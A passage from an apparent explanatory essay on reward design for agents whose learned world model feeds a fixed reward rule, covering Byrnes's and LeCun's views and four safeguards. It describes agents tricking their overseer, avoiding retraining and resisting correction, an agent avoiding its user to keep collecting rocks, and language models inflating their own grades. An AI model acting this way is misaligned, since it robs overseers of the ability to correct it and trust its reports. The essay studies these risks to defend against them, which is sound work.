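A reader who replied to Byrnes in 2025 proposed a similar rule for rewards, which would subtract about five standard deviations from any uncertain estimate. Byrnes had already warned in the essay that penalising unfamiliar situations would also stop an AI from coming up with new ideas. The reader answered that the agent should first look for a safe way to learn more, such as a small experiment, and then reconsider the plan. Current JEPA planners are poorly equipped to do this because, according to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational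 Free Energy*, none has a term that gives credit for exploring a wide range of future states.

The penalty also depends on the model being uncertain wherever it is wrong, so a harmful plan will pass if the model confidently misjudges it.

### A learner that outgrows its overseer

So far, the agent has exploited mistakes without needing to know about them. A more capable agent might understand how its reward rule works and deliberately mislead it. In a 2020 comment on one of Byrnes's essays about the brain, a reader suggested that if the cortex became much more powerful while the older parts of the brain stayed the same, it could probably find ways to trick them into giving more reward, or to avoid being retrained.

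Byrnes agreed that, by default, the learning part would at some point become clever enough to undermine the other part, and the values it had then would become permanent. He also explained why an agent might object to being retrained. He wouldn't mind if his favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children.

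Byrnes suggested two possible defences. An AI's overseer could be more complex than a brainstem, perhaps consisting of many copies of a weaker AI that run faster than the agent and can inspect its internal activity. Designers could also try to make the agent want its overseer to keep working. He was not confident that either would succeed.

LeCun is more optimistic. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weaknesses in existing protections, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. An unchangeable cost module would help against an agent that tries to rewrite its reward rule, but not against one that leaves the rule intact and gives it misleading inputs through the learned model.

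### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Independent sensors let the reward rule check the learned model's beliefs against evidence that the model didn't produce. The brainstem has its own pathways for sight and taste, and designers could connect a second thermometer directly to a robot's reward code. But sensors measure only the present, so they can't check what a plan will lead to. They can also be wrong, as when a calorie-free drink tastes sweet whatever the cortex has learned about it. For more abstract qualities, such as whether an AI is being honest, there may be no sensor.

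Frequent ground-truth correction repairs predictors that have gone wrong. Without it, a prediction can end up confirming itself, as in Byrnes's enzyme circuit when the innate part always defers, and language models that set their own reward learned to inflate their grades. But correction takes time. If one correction arrives each day and halves the error, an error of 8 takes three days to shrink to 1. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could act on the mistake 3,000 times before then, and later correction can't undo any irreversible actions. The agent must also be unable to influence the source of the correction, which is hard to ensure when the source is a person.

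Limiting what the agent can edit protects the reward rule, the predictors and the agent's records, but the agent can still influence the reward through permitted actions, such as the reset that Metoyer's agents used. Designers also can't freeze the predictors completely, because the predictors have to keep learning. An agent that can't edit a predictor may still be able to retrain it by choosing certain experiences.

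An agent that judges plans by its present reward rule has no reason to change that rule or its future beliefs, as in the warm-room example. But a strange thought that misleads its current predictors will still get a high score. And if the rule is wrong, the agent may resist correction, like the agent that avoided its user and kept collecting rocks.

These safeguards work better together. Sensors and corrections keep the inputs accurate, while limits on editing protect the sensors and corrections from the agent. Judging plans by the present rule gives the agent less reason to get around those limits. Even with all four safeguards, a predictor can stay wrong about something that nobody checks.

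### When is the flexibility worth the risk?

Letting a learned model feed a fixed reward rule is most useful when mistakes do little harm and a measurement soon follows the prediction, as it does for a mouse's hunger neurons. A warehouse robot, for example, could use a learned model to predict how much charge each route would leave in its battery. The rule could then penalise a bad route before the battery ran low, which it could not do using the battery's sensor alone. The sensor would show by the end of each trip whether the prediction was right, and the worst mistake would strand one robot.

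Suppose an AI manages a company's research for years, and its reward depends on a learned estimate of whether the directors would approve of its plans. Results might take years to arrive, and the AI would write many of the reports the directors use to judge the results. It could compare thousands of plans, and a single bad one might do permanent damage. In this case, a learned estimate is dangerous as the main source of reward, because almost nothing would correct its errors in time. A reward based only on visible results would also be unsafe, since the AI could influence how those results looked.

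Between these cases, whether the flexibility is useful or hazardous depends largely on how the agent's abilities compare with those of whatever checks it. This can change even if the reward rule stays the same. If the warehouse robot gets a better planner but keeps the same predictors, it will compare more routes and find more whose forecasts are too optimistic.
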